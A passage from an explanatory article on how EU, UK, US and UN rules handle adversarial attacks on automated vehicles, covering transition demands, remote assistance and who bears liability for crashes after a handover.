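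The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing the problem. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial inputs, which the article calls adversarial examples. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it safely. Neither article makes human takeover the required response to an attack.

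Articles 14 and 15 also apply to vehicles only indirectly. The Act excludes cars approved under EU vehicle law from most of its direct requirements, and treats aircraft and drones covered by EU aviation law in a similar way. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future rules for those sectors. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but neither date will by itself make Article 14 or 15 binding on carmakers.

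### The user-in-charge in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the person's legal position more directly than the UN rules do. It creates the role of user-in-charge, someone in the vehicle who can take control while an authorised feature is driving. She doesn't have to watch the road, but she must be able to respond to a transition demand. The demand must be perceptible to her and leave her enough time to prepare and take over. The vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to deal safely with her failure to respond.

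While the feature is driving, she has immunity from criminal offences arising from how the vehicle drives, such as dangerous driving or speeding. She remains responsible for other matters, including insurance. The immunity ends when the transition period ends, even if she has not touched the controls. The company behind the feature, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

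The Act's protection depends heavily on the transition period being long enough. If an attack left time for only two seconds of safe driving after a demand, the user would not get the chance that Parliament intended. The better reading is that a car in this position has to make itself safe and use the demand only to invite help.

Vehicles with nobody in charge need a licensed operator. Most of the detail still depends on secondary legislation. As of June 2025, the government planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

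### Rules for remote assistants

The United States has relied on voluntary federal guidance for driverless vehicles. In July 2026 its road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on new guidance that might include a chapter on remote assistance. GlobalAutoRegs gives July 2027 as the end of the comment period. The American vote for the UN's global regulation does not immediately change the reliance on voluntary guidance. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text, but may decline if it gives a reason.

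Since 2018, binding rules in California have required companies testing driverless cars to maintain a communication link between each vehicle and a trained remote operator. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires companies from July 2026 to staff a dedicated phone line for emergency services and, within two minutes of an official request, direct their vehicles to leave or avoid an area. These duties address the problems San Francisco's dispatchers had in the December 2025 outage. They don't set a maximum time for answering a vehicle that is waiting for help, or require the assistant to have a second source of information when a camera is suspect.

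The UN rules may eventually deal with unanswered requests. In October the United Kingdom proposed separating remote assistance from remote driving, and suggested possible requirements for how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Driver-availability monitoring does not apply to these vehicles because they have no driver.

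### Who answers for a crash seconds after a handover?

Suppose an attack makes a car drift towards a barrier, and the car issues a transition demand three seconds before it crashes. The attacker is most obviously to blame, and in England and Wales it is already a crime to interfere with a traffic sign in an obviously dangerous way. But police may never find the attacker, in which case the blame could fall on the driver or the manufacturer.

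If the driver was still looking up and had not yet taken the wheel when the car crashed, British law would protect her from prosecution for the way it drove. If she took the wheel after two seconds and steered badly, she was driving again, and a court would ask what a careful and competent driver would have done in that position. She is therefore legally safest if she hasn't touched the controls, which gives her an awkward incentive to wait when a quick response might save someone. Courts can correct for this by taking full account of the situation she faced when she took over.

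The rules for Level 2 are harsher on the driver. The UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, explicitly state that these systems never replace the driver, who remains responsible for control. Legally, no handover occurs, even if an attack steers the car out of its lane in under a second.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned about this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand with unreliable readings.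 The pilots made serious errors, but Elish objects to accounts that separate those errors from the automation that had left them unprepared. A driver who had to take over during a sensor attack would be in much the same position, with far less training.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber's own failures make this split look lopsided, but the safety driver had some control, which she didn't use because she was watching television instead of the road.

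The best argument for holding drivers responsible is that someone who has agreed to stay ready, has enough time and can see the danger is often the last person able to prevent harm. A law that excused such drivers whatever they did would encourage people to ignore the takeover alert. FCAI, which represents the Australian car industry, goes much further, arguing that for the next several years the human driver should be responsible at every level of automation, even while the system is engaged. This rule would be simple to apply and would suit the companies FCAI represents, but it would make people answer for driving they had been told they need not watch.

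Responsibility can be shared between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In a crash caused by an attack, the driver's share should depend on what an attentive person could have done with the time and information available. It would usually be close to zero for the fast road-patch attack, but it could be large if the car had flagged a doubtful sign ten seconds ahead with a clear instruction to brake.

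The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it harder for a manufacturer to blame the attacker. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and requires courts to consider cyber security requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The victim still has to establish a defect, and a successful attack does not by itself make a car defective.

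Proving what happened may be the hardest part. The data recorder that Regulation 157 requires must log the reason for each transition demand, but its list of reasons covers planned and unplanned events, system failures and various driver actions, with no entry for a suspected attack. The recorder must keep events in order, but its timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, which may not be enough to tell whether a driver had one second to respond or three. A manufacturer could record the flag, its exact time and the sensor images that triggered it. Without that record, a court might see only that the car issued a transition demand and the driver crashed.
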